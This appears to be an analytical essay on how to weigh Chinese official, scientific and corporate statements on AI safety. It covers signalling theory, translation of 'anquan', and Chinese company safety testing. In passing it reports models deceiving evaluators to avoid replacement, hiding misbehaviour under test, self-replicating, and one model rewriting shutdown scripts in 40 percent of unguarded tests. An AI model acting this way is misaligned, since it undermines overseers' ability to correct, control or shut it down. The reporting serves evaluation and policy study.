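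By November, both the foreigners and the dissent were gone. Qing stated the danger directly, though with "might" and "possibly". Much of the advice stayed the same. Both texts contain nearly identical recommendations for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and the same phrase about keeping AI always under human control. The warning about survival is therefore the part of the essay that deserves attention, since the sentence about human control is routine.

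The warning comes near the end of a paragraph on risks that cross borders, after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing calls the threat to survival more alarming than these, then says that no country can manage such risks alone. The essay presents it as one of several reasons for international governance. Elsewhere, Qing complains that a few rich countries own 87 percent of large models, and that certain countries use export controls to split the AI industry.

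Qing wants countries to share safety tools, leave room for industrial experiment, draw red lines and help poorer countries build AI, rather than slow its development. Because mutual trust is low, Qing proposes starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster rescue. This list leaves out the risk that Qing finds most alarming. The omission does not show that the warning was insincere, since diplomats often start with easy subjects, but anyone who quotes the warning as an offer to negotiate about superintelligence should also quote the list.

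On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website reprinted most of the essay in two parts. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) covers the problems, and *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) covers the remedies. The first repeats the sentence about human survival word for word, so the editors were evidently still willing to publish it. But the reprint gives the sentence no more authority, because it comes from the same journal. The same sentence in a *People's Daily* editorial or a speech by a Politburo member would be a much bigger development.

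### The doubt over one word

The essay's term for "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*). *Baofa* ordinarily means an outbreak or eruption, but it can also mean a sudden surge, for example in demand. The more literal word for an explosion is *baozha* (爆炸). *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (Yu, 2026), a column on existential risk and frontier AI for the website Sina Finance, uses 智能爆炸 (*zhineng baozha*) for the idea familiar to Western safety researchers, in which AI begins to improve its own algorithms and a decade of progress fits into a year or less.

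Qing may therefore have meant a period in which AI quickly becomes much more capable, whether people or AI systems make the improvements. According to jacquesthibs, this is the "intelligence burst" that some Chinese readers see. But the essay says earlier that advanced AI agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution, and the sentence itself follows the usual order of the standard Western argument, from the burst to goals that diverge from human expectations and then to human survival. The stronger translation is probably right, though one column by another author cannot establish how *Qiushi* uses its terms.

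The threat to human survival is explicit in either translation. The choice of word matters for the narrower question of whether Party writers have adopted the specific theory that AI could improve itself beyond human control. An English reader who sees "intelligence explosion" will assume that they have.

### How well the method predicts

The best evidence for the method comes from military crises, but even that evidence is mixed. In 1999, after Taiwan's president Lee Teng-hui described relations with the mainland as "special state-to-state" relations, Beijing's warnings became the sharpest since the Cold War. *People's Daily* revived the "observer" article, a format it had not used since the 1960s, and printed six commentator articles in ten days that September. The warnings then stopped, and China did not attack.

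Godwin and Miller can explain the difference between 1979 and 1999, because the warnings were meant to deter and deterrence sometimes works. But this makes their method hard to refute, since an attack confirms that the warnings were serious and peace can confirm that they worked. They also studied crises whose outcomes they already knew. The ladder is a fairly good measure of how seriously the leadership regards a matter, which is useful but not enough to predict what the leadership will do.

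The Third Plenum clause did reasonably well by this standard. In 2024 Sheehan advised readers to watch for new institutions devoted to the safety of the most advanced AI. CnAISDA appeared the next year, as did a safety framework that gave more attention to loss of control. The reading of "AI safety" as something broader than censorship now looks correct. But the clause gave little idea of what form action would take, and neither the association nor the framework is a binding regulation. Sheehan also relied on more than the text, since he had heard rumours that influential people in Chinese AI were lobbying for a safety institute.

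Close reading once misled Sheehan himself. The Cyberspace Administration of China weakened its draft rules on generative AI before issuing the final version, after other parts of the bureaucracy objected, so Sheehan expected the regulator to leave companies more freedom. He told Colville that, in talking to entrepreneurs at the 2024 World AI Conference, he learned officials were still constantly testing models and changing their minds from one day to the next about what content was unacceptable. He had been right that the text was milder, but enforcement had not eased nearly as much.

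Analysts can also read too much into small changes. When *Qiushi*'s website reprinted Qing's essay in two parts, eight days after Xi met Trump, it left out the middle section, which contains the complaint about export controls. The omission could be a gesture to Washington, but it is at least as likely that an editor wanted one article about problems and another about solutions. The article on solutions still includes an objection to countries that put their own security above everyone else's. The method has no rule for deciding when a difference is too small to mean anything.

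### Scientists on the ladder

Godwin and Miller's ranking does not include scientists. The lowest-ranked leaders in it are provincial Party chiefs and governors, and signed articles do not count. Someone who followed the rules strictly would ignore almost everything Yao or Zeng has said.

A statement's rank can be a poor guide to whether leaders will later adopt its language, as the phrase about human control shows. The phrase appeared in the 2021 norms, which were soft law from a single ministry and, as Sheehan notes, did not necessarily represent what the leadership thought. An analyst would have been right to rank the norms low. Yet Xi later adopted the phrase, so in this case the theme was a better clue to what the leadership would say than the rank was. However, expert committees produce a great many phrases, and nobody seems to have counted how many go no further.

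The ladder measures how much approval a statement has received from the leadership. Scientists matter mainly because their ideas may reach the leadership, and this happens before there is an authoritative text to rank. Once there is one, readers usually cannot see the scientist's part in it. Neither Qing nor Zhong cites a Chinese scientist, so readers cannot tell from their texts whether Yao or Zeng influenced *Qiushi*.

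A scientist's remarks in an official outlet are particularly hard to grade. In February 2026 the state newspaper *China Daily* published Zeng's views on superintelligence in *Superintelligence development* (2026), under the heading "Better slow than sorry". The piece is an interview with one researcher, and the interviewer, Peng Fei, is a commentator at *People's Daily*. A careless analyst might see Peng's job title and employer and place the piece on the second rung, mistaking it for a commentator article, which is an unsigned text that speaks for the newspaper.

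At the end of Zeng's China Daily article, one paragraph praises China's plans for a shared future for humanity and its Global AI Governance Initiative in phrases that any official might use. The next concludes that it is better "to slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible situation, which goes further than the *Qiushi* essay. Analysts of Party texts treat a departure from the standard wording as a possible change of policy, but the simpler explanation here is that Zeng has been saying this sort of thing for years. The official phrases are no easier to interpret, since Zeng may believe them, he may have added them to make the rest acceptable, or an editor may have added them.

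The method also assumes that speakers follow a common line. Godwin and Miller can treat one Politburo member's remark on foreign policy as evidence of the leadership's consensus because all leaders are expected to express it. Nobody expects this of computer scientists, and Gao and Yao disagreed in public about how near AGI was. If Yao's language became stronger next year, the cause could equally be a new instruction or a new experimental result.

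A scientist's personal standing is a poorer guide than institutional rank to how much weight a statement deserves. Gao has briefed the Politburo, and Xi wrote personally to Yao to congratulate him on twenty years of work in China. Sheehan told Colville that he would not be surprised if Yao had also briefed people at that level, but that outsiders have to infer whether Yao's message gets through. He also said that "we don't really know" what the leaders themselves understand about AI.

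## Weighing a statement by its audience, its cost and later conduct

The ladder of authority does not cover computer scientists, so analysts need another way to judge how much weight to give a warning from Yao or Zeng. One way is to ask whether a scientist who did not believe the warning would have given it anyway. Economists and political scientists have general answers to this kind of question, which explain why a signature on an English-language open letter is weaker evidence than it looks.

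### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that costs the speaker nothing and that the listener cannot check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled it with a sender who knows something the receiver does not. The receiver hears the sender's message, then takes an action that affects them both. They found that when the two want somewhat different things, the sender cannot credibly give the exact truth, only a range in which it falls. The closer their interests, the more the receiver can learn.

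An invented example shows why. Suppose the danger from AI lies somewhere on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A scientist knows the value and wants a foreign government to act as though it were 0.1 higher. If the government believed exact figures, the scientist would add 0.1 to each, and the government would learn not to believe them. But the government can still believe the scientist's report that the danger is "low" or "high". If "low" means below 0.3 and "high" means above it, the government will act on the average of the range it hears, 0.15 or 0.65. A scientist who knows that the value is exactly 0.3 wants the government to act on 0.4, which is halfway between those averages, and so has no preference between the two words. The scientist does better by saying "low" when the value is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and so has no reason to lie. If the scientist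 wants to inflate the danger by 0.25 or more, no dividing line removes the incentive to lie, and the government should ignore the message.

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, a sender whose interests are identical to the receiver's can reveal everything, while one whose interests are directly opposed can convey nothing useful. China and the United States are between these extremes, and their position varies by subject. Both would suffer if an AI system escaped human control, so a Chinese warning about that can be informative even though making it requires no sacrifice. Their interests conflict more over American restrictions on computing power. At the 2026 World AI Conference, several people argued to Graylin and colleagues that these restrictions can harm safety by leaving Chinese laboratories less computing power for testing. The argument may be right, but China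 wants the restrictions lifted, so people would probably make it even if it were wrong.

Scientists also face some penalty for making false statements. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places lying without penalty at one end of a continuum and fully verifiable evidence at the other. Yao would lose other theorists' respect if he misdescribed an algorithm to them, so his technical claims are some distance from the no-penalty end. A forecast about the coming decades is closer to it, because no colleague can prove him wrong yet.

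Some acts are more convincing than any statement because they would be too costly for someone who did not mean them. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that state leaders can send. They can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as a troop mobilisation, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that their own citizens will punish them for breaking. Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind, though Fearon acknowledged that this does not hold in every real case.

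A government that built a large AI testing institute would be sinking costs. One that promised its citizens it would halt training at a stated level of danger would be tying its hands. Such a promise would constrain China's government less, because no opposition party there can campaign on a broken promise. A scientist can do something similar on a smaller scale by spending years on safety research or by criticising a policy that his employer supports.

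The cost must also deter insincere people. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that committed people can set themselves apart by sending a signal that uncommitted people are unlikely to send. Flying to London for an IDAIS meeting takes time and money, but a scientist who did not care about AI risk might still go because they would enjoy the trip.

This theory suggests asking whether a scientist gave his warning to a Chinese audience, whether he lost anything by giving it, and whether later conduct matched it. The audience matters because a speaker's reasons to exaggerate depend on who is listening. For example, someone who wants to slow down American companies gains little by frightening Chinese regulators.

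### The audience of Framework 2.0

In October 2025 Sheehan and Singer asked who the second AI Safety Governance Framework was for. They reasoned that if it was mainly for foreigners, it was part of China's AI diplomacy, but if it was mainly for Chinese readers, it was more likely to show what Chinese experts really thought and what regulators would do next.

The standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre, both under the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the framework. Leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to it. The framework covers nearly thirty risks.

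An appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control and says people should keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control", in effect an off switch. It also uses the phrase "loss of control" for the spread of knowledge about missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The danger there is that extremists might use an AI system to find out how to make such weapons, and the proposed remedy is to keep sensitive material out of the training data. An analyst who counts how often "loss of control" appears in the English text would therefore be counting two different dangers.

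Some signs point to a foreign audience. The drafters wrote that the first version was meant to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and to build consensus among governments. Both versions came with an official English translation, and the second includes a call for countries to share information about AI threats.

Other signs suggest that the framework was intended for Chinese regulators and developers. The agencies released it during China's Cybersecurity Week instead of waiting a week for the UN General Assembly. At the UN, China presented a different and vaguer initiative on spreading the use of AI. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. Within four months of the framework's first version, it had also drafted a list of the standards needed to implement that version. In a Chinese-language explainer, Hong Yanqing,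 a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, described the treatment of extreme risks as one of the most important changes.

Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework was mainly for domestic use, and the evidence supports them, though some of it is weak. Translating a finished document takes little effort, so a translation is weak evidence of whom the document was for. The release date may mean only that an agency likes to launch documents at its own event. The work on standards is much better evidence, because standards take effort and impress few foreigners. However, the finished standards that Sheehan and Singer mention are about labelling AI-generated content, and content control has long been the main purpose of China's binding AI rules. TC260 evidently takes its framework seriously, but it had yet to show that it took the pages on loss of control as seriously as the rest.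 A third version followed in September 2026.

### Zeng Yi in People's Daily

The framework has many authors and does not name any of the scientists who worry most. A better test of an individual is a dialogue between Zeng Yi and the commentator Peng Fei, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), which *People's Daily* printed on page 7 on 9 January 2026. *China Daily* published excerpts from it in English as an interview five weeks later, so readers can compare what editors gave each audience.

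The Chinese version is more alarming. In it, Zeng says that mainstream language models have used deception to protect themselves when faced with replacement, and have hidden bad behaviour when they detected that they were being tested. He describes the core risk of superintelligence as loss of control and failed alignment, where the system's goals do not match human values. He adds that AI will inevitably learn bad behaviour from the human record on the internet. The English excerpts omit all of this, though they keep his warning that small deviations could have catastrophic results and his advice to slow down.

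The Chinese version is also more critical of foreign countries. Peng complains that some developed countries have the accelerator "pressed to the floor". Zeng replies that developed countries with advanced technology have a particular duty not to build superintelligence blindly while rules are lacking. The English text omits Peng's questions and assigns the duty to countries "with advanced AI technologies", which would include China.

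If the purpose had been to frighten foreigners into slowing down, the English version should have included the evidence about deceptive models. Its absence counts only slightly against the strategic reading, because *China Daily* may have cut the text for length. The comparison helps less in choosing between the sincere and state-signal readings. *People's Daily* would hardly have printed a long warning about superintelligence if its editors thought the leadership objected. A Chinese audience may also like to hear that the reckless countries are the rich foreign ones.

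Some statements reach both foreign and Chinese audiences. In July 2026 Zeng told the World Peace Forum, an international conference in Beijing, that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed. The Chinese news site Guancha put the remark in its headline, *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). Foreigners could hear the speech in the hall and Chinese readers could see it online, so an analyst can learn little from asking who it was for.

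### What the speaker paid

Zeng's warnings do not seem to have hurt his career. He heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, and Guancha introduced him as a chair professor at Renmin University. Someone in that position could believe the warnings and still benefit from giving them, because an institute for AI safety matters more when people think AI is dangerous.

Chinese scientists who warn of existential threats from AI may face some political penalty. According to Thorbecke's Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Chinese officials publicly dismiss such threats as American fearmongering, so a scientist who warns of them would be contradicting officials. But *People's Daily* and *Qiushi* have both printed such warnings in 2026, so the penalty is probably small by now. It may have been larger a few years ago, when nobody could be sure how officials would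 react. This is one reason to give early statements more weight than recent ones.

A young researcher who leaves the university system to work on AI safety gives up much more than a dean who signs a letter. Nick Corvino argued in ChinaTalk in October 2026, according to EconoTimes, that independent safety researchers have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. Foreign charities cannot easily help, because Chinese law requires them to register an office or send the money through a Chinese partner. Of the 28 key research groups that Concordia AI counted, 20 were at universities. The young researcher's choice is therefore better evidence of belief than the dean's signature, although English-language readers are much more likely to hear about the letter.

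### Research as conduct

Conduct is evidence about a speaker only if the speaker had some say in it. DeepSeek's behaviour is evidence about DeepSeek, and perhaps its regulators, but hardly about whether Yao means what he says.

Zhou Bowen's statements are easier to check against his conduct because he runs a laboratory, Shanghai AI Lab. In 2024 he argued that research should shift towards safety. In July 2025 the laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which assesses frontier models in seven areas of risk, including strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. The laboratory also co-authored roughly a tenth of the Chinese papers on frontier safety that Concordia AI counted for its 2026 report. This work is consistent with what Zhou said, though a state-affiliated laboratory would also do it if the state wanted it.

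Chinese AI safety research has grown quickly. Concordia AI counted 57 papers for April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, EconoTimes reports. Many of the papers cover topics other than loss of control. An earlier Concordia AI survey included work on whether models withstand attempts to trick them and on tracing the origin of AI-generated material. But it also found that researchers who test models were paying more attention to power-seeking and to chemical or biological misuse, having previously concentrated on bias and offensive content.

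### Companies and their tests

Companies would have to carry out most safety measures, and their record is poorer. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the model for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine had a result available by launch, and 813 had no safety disclosure. These figures fall short of the promises of testing and openness that Chinese companies made in December 2024, which *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares with those of Western companies.

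The figure somewhat overstates the problem. Nine companies cannot have produced 857 cutting-edge models, so many must be small or minor versions that hardly need a report on catastrophic risk. SemiAnalysis also could not see private tests.

DeepSeek appears to have evaluated its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* relays this claim from a *South China Morning Post* story based on unnamed sources. The scope and date of the tests are unknown. If DeepSeek had wanted only good publicity, it would have had little reason to test in secret, so someone in the company or the government probably wanted to know the results. But outsiders cannot put much trust in a test they have not seen. DeepSeek did publish some safety findings in a September 2025 *Nature* paper, which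 also acknowledged that people might misuse openly shared models, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025).

The company has since allowed outsiders to see much more. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, became public in November 2026 and covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia designed and ran the tests, the two sides agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings.

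Some of the findings are unflattering. In Concordia AI's tests without added guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant cases, which would have kept it running. With guardrails, it did so in 12 percent. The higher figure matters because anyone can download the model and run it without guardrails. Deliberate attacks on the model's safeguards lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Concordia AI cautions that the model often recognised the shutdown test as a test, which makes the result harder to interpret.

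DeepSeek came fairly close to tying its hands here, because it gave up control over the findings before it could know them all. The risk was limited, though, because the model turned out to have weaker dangerous capabilities than the leading models, and Concordia sells consulting, which gives it some reason to keep its customers happy. The version number suggests that the model was released in mid-August. If so, the public had it for about three months before the results came out.

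Other companies also changed their behaviour in autumn 2026. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for its Hy4 model. The card included outside tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest model closed. Moonshot's decision is the most convincing costly signal of the three, since some customers would have paid for the ability it removed. Alibaba may have acted out of caution, but a company can also charge more for a model that nobody else can copy.

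Companies may be doing all this to satisfy regulators. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a compliance obligation and not as a research priority, while the authorities still concentrated on content. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. Companies that worked mainly on what regulators check would probably produce this pattern, but misuse may also be easier to prevent. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes one official scheme, in which a state research institute invites companies to register for testing. A company might take part early because it expects such tests to become compulsory, even if it is not worried about loss of control.

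### An invented calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much the audience can matter. The numbers below are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. An undecided reader starts by giving each of the three readings a probability of one third. The reader then estimates how likely a statement would be if each reading were correct, multiplies each estimate by one third, and divides each product by the sum of all three so that the results add up to one.

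| | Sincere | State-signal | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance of an English joint letter | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Probability after the letter | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Chance of an early warning in Chinese, at home | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability after that warning instead | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The letter barely changes the probabilities, because a worried scientist, an approved spokesman and a strategist hoping to slow America down would all willingly sign it. The early warning in Chinese doubles the probability of the sincere reading, because a spokesman would have waited for the state to take up the subject and a strategist would have written in English. A reader who treats the two statements as independent ends up with probabilities of about 0.69 for the sincere reading, 0.20 for the spokesman and 0.11 for the strategist, almost the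 same as after the Chinese warning alone.

Two reasonable people can update correctly on the same speech and still disagree, because they may start from different probabilities. A sceptic might begin with 0.1 for the sincere reading, 0.3 for state-signal and 0.6 for strategic. The same Chinese warning would bring the sceptic only to one third for each reading, which is where the undecided reader started.

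It also matters whether a statement came early. Zeng's dialogue in *People's Daily* was in Chinese, but it appeared after officials had taken up the subject, when an approved spokesman might well have said the same. If the chance of such a statement under the state-signal reading rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the undecided reader ends at 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08. The strategic reading still looks unlikely, but the other two are now close.

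A scientist may believe the warning, have approval to give it and think that it helps China. The calculation leaves out this overlap in motives because it treats the three readings as mutually exclusive, with probabilities that sum to one.

The three readings also leave out career ambition. Chinese audiences reward statements too, with grants, committee seats and institutes to run, so a scientist might talk about AI risk to get ahead at home. If we add a fourth reading for career motives, start all four at one quarter, and assume a 0.4 chance that a careerist would have given the early Chinese warning, the probability of the sincere reading falls from 0.67 to 0.46, and careerism comes second at 0.31.

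## Recurring misreadings, beginning with the word for "safety"

Misunderstandings of Chinese statements on AI safety often begin with the word *anquan* (安全), which can be translated as "safety" or "security". In English, "safety" usually refers to preventing accidents and "security" to preventing attacks and abuse. Chinese officials also use *anquan* for state security, which in practice includes control over what people can read. A translator into English has to choose among these meanings even when the Chinese writer did not.

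Translators choose different words even for the same text. One much-disputed example is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for chatbots and similar services from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China. Its Chinese authors gave it an English title that begins "Basic security requirements". CSET's translators preferred "safety" because they thought the standard was mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems. Much of the standard deals with politically unwelcome text, which an English reader would not expect from either word.

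Sometimes the English changes while the Chinese stays the same. In December 2024 a group of Chinese companies published a pledge under the English title "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments". CnAISDA's expanded version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, followed in July 2025. Both Chinese titles use only *anquan*, so someone who compared the English titles might think the companies had become newly concerned about security. Concordia AI noted a previous switch by official translators, who chose "safety" for the Third Plenum clause after using "security" in some earlier documents.

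### The December 2024 pledge

Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The English text lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest", so a search for its usual name finds nothing. The companies promised to appoint safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public about their models' limits and risks, and research frontier safety.

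In January 2025 Singer wrote that the pledge showed a "surprising consensus" between leading Chinese and American developers. He compared it with the commitments that sixteen companies from several countries had made at an AI summit in Seoul the previous May. Some of the wording was identical, so he concluded that the Chinese authors had probably drawn directly on the Seoul text. An important difference, he reported, was that only the Seoul companies agreed to set red lines for dangerous capabilities and to plan what they would do if a model crossed one.

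The pledge came from an industry alliance that works under a government ministry. Singer thought this gave it more weight, because the alliance's earlier recommendations had led to Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. He hoped more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul text itself. Within weeks, MiniMax and 01.AI had signed it, according to MLex (2025). With Zhipu, which had signed earlier, that made three of the seventeen.

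Singer overstated the similarity in one respect. He wrote that both groups had promised to identify severe threats through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model. The Chinese companies did promise red-teaming, but the tests they described for large models concern understanding, reasoning and performance in fields such as health care, finance and law. That sounds closer to quality control than to a search for catastrophic dangers. Their only reference to anything like loss of control is a promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, which they listed after bias and discrimination.

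The July 2025 version adds a promise to prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk situations, which a hopeful reader could fairly count as further convergence. But it drops the phrase about uncontrollable elements, so the companies promised slightly less on loss of control than they had seven months before.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the broader claim in a newsletter headline that China cares about the same safety risks as "us" (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 422*). He was discussing Shanghai AI Lab's tests of about twenty Chinese and Western models, not the pledge. The researchers had checked, for example, whether an AI agent would copy itself onto other machines without permission, and found the greatest risk in Alibaba's Qwen models. Clark saw an almost complete overlap between the risks they studied and those that American companies report on. He also noticed that the laboratory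 did not test whether models follow Party doctrine, although many Chinese companies run such a test. His article supports only a narrower claim, that researchers at one state-affiliated laboratory study the same dangers as American companies do.

### Colville's reply

Alex Colville responded to Singer, Clark and Sheehan for the China Media Project in July 2025, and called the convergence imagined. Sheehan was an odd target, since the summary of Sheehan's 2024 article already warned that Beijing's concerns were linked to geopolitical competition. But Colville examined what Chinese companies must do in the name of *anquan* before they can launch a chatbot, which the others had mostly passed over.

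Providers must file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and meet the national standard. This requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which they must update at least monthly. The standard lists 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of a model's sampled output must be free of all of them. Violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list. A set of sample questions, partly written by an organisation that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity.

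According to Colville, ten of the pledge's seventeen signatories helped to draft this standard. The published list of drafters supports his count if affiliates such as Huawei's cloud business are included. He inferred that the companies probably meant much the same thing by *anquan* in both documents.

He also tried three Chinese chatbots. When he asked in English for exchange programmes on Uyghur cultural preservation, the models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and described the government's efforts to preserve traditional culture. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes but also praised official work in the region. In reply to another question, Zhipu's model denied that Taiwan had any "democratization process".

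The trials show that the Party's content rules affect the finished models, even in English. They do not show whether a company worries about losing control of AI, because it can train its chatbot to avoid discussing Taiwan and still worry that it could not shut down an AI agent. The standard is also a poor guide to what *anquan* means elsewhere, since it mainly covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Studying only an American company's hate speech rules would give a similarly odd picture of American AI safety.

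The standard's predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), is better evidence on whether content control excludes other concerns. Like the later standard, it lists 31 risks, some of them familiar to Western regulators, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information. In the same document, the committee instructed companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for models that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The committee evidently knew about the dangers that Yao and Zeng describe, and it used *anquan* for both those dangers and content control.

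Companies had to test for forbidden content and meet a pass rate, but there was no test or threshold for an AI that copies itself. The sentence about deception and self-copying was in a chapter of general provisions, and the 2025 standard has no such chapter.

Regulators have dealt with loss of control mostly in a guidance document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version, in September 2024, already included the possibility that AI might seek power and compete with humans for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times (2026). In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that name "operational loss of control" as a risk and require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. Regulators are therefore concerned with both loss of control and content,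 but they have put much more force behind controlling content.

The difference probably affected products. In written questions to Clark published by the U.S. Congress (2025), a representative recalled his testimony that DeepSeek's R1 model had answered questions about biological weapons with minimal refusal. A later version of R1 was among the models that gave Colville a stock answer about Uyghur culture. This is weak evidence at best, because Clark's company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek and the two versions of R1 differ.

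The content rules can also mislead hopeful readers. The introduction to a podcast interview with Concordia's Brian Tse, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, describes China's pre-release testing requirements as stronger than any in the United States. They are, but a listener may imagine tests for dangerous capabilities, when the bank of 2,000 questions is mostly for finding forbidden or harmful content. Readers can avoid most of these mistakes by asking what a text requires someone to do, since *anquan* covers measures as different as a list of political questions and an off switch.

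The two countries may not need to mean the same thing by "safety" for work that each can do alone. In July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment argued that agreeing to do the same things was far less important than each country getting better at safety, which seems right for such work. But in a joint slowdown, each government would have to check whether the other was keeping the agreement, and they could hardly do that without a shared definition of the danger.

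### One voice taken for China

Clark's headline makes the common mistake of attributing a view to "China" when the evidence is about one laboratory, scientist or official. Sceptical readers make the same mistake, often because of a single official rebuff.

In *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (15 September 2026), Thorbecke wrote that Beijing's more immediate nightmare was people using AI to tear society apart, and contrasted this with American fears of rogue AI. Thorbecke cited a Chinese rebuff of American "fearmongering" and an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen put deepfakes and influence operations first and cyber threats second, and did not mention extinction. But Chen runs an intelligence service, so he would naturally begin with hostile foreigners and hackers, whereas a health minister would list different risks.

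The Straits Times had carried the Reuters report on China's preparations for loss of control a day earlier. It describes several years of official documents, including an expert commentary on the CAC's website that explains the 2025 framework as a guard against threats to human survival. It also quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control. This evidence rules out the idea that Chinese leaders regard loss of control as purely an American fantasy, though it doesn't prove that they seriously worry about extinction.

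Three weeks later, the same columnist gave a fuller account in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). The column mentions the third version of the safety framework, which warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and asks whether it could exceed human control. It also cites a paper co-authored by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which describes the behaviour of AI agents as potentially "untrustworthy". The account was fuller because Thorbecke had drawn on more sources, not because Beijing had changed its position.

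Both impressions can come from the same newspaper. The Chinese report on worried Anthropic researchers that Cowhig translated in September 2026 appeared in *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, under a headline about a "Doomsday Warning". That same month, *Global Times* attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI as a Cold War tactic. Reporting a danger is consistent with distrusting the company that warns of it, but a foreigner who saw only one of the two articles would probably misjudge the newspaper, and would be even more likely to misjudge the country.

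Suspicious readers also treat Chinese scientists as government officials. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI regulation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Some Chinese scientists do advise their government, but as advisers they cannot make commitments on its behalf.

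Averages for whole countries can mislead in the same way. American models score better on safety than Chinese ones in Concordia AI's scores for 47 models, but The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that most of the gap disappears if OpenAI and Anthropic are left out. The results for a particular Chinese model are a better guide to how it will behave than the average for Chinese models.

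### Scientists, students and the public

Statements by a few senior scientists are weak evidence of what other Chinese people think, and polls of the public are equally weak evidence of what the scientists think. The survey of elite students that the Jamestown Foundation published in August 2024 is useful because it covers a group between the two. Two researchers at Peking University questioned 1,028 students, about half from their own university and half from Tsinghua, on 18–20 April 2024. They recruited through online forums open only to current students and paid each participant between 3 and 20 yuan. About 60 percent were men, which the researchers believed was close to the proportion at the two universities.

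| Question | Yes or agree | No or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more good than harm? | 80% | 7.5% |
| Should the government regulate AI? | 85% | 6% |
| Should developers pause large AI systems for at least six months? | 35% | 43% |
| Could AI threaten the existence of the human race? | 17% | 64% |
| Will AI develop safely without US-China cooperation? | 26% | 61% |

The remaining students were neutral or unsure. Asked separately to rank possible causes of human extinction, they put AI last, behind nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and natural disasters.

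American adults also put AI last when Rethink Priorities, an American research group, asked them almost the same question, so this last result doesn't show that young Chinese are unusually relaxed about AI, though it is easy to misread that way. When the students ranked only the dangers of AI, existential risk received the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance. The students seem to have thought that AI was unlikely to destroy humanity, but some still considered that possibility the most worrying thing about AI.

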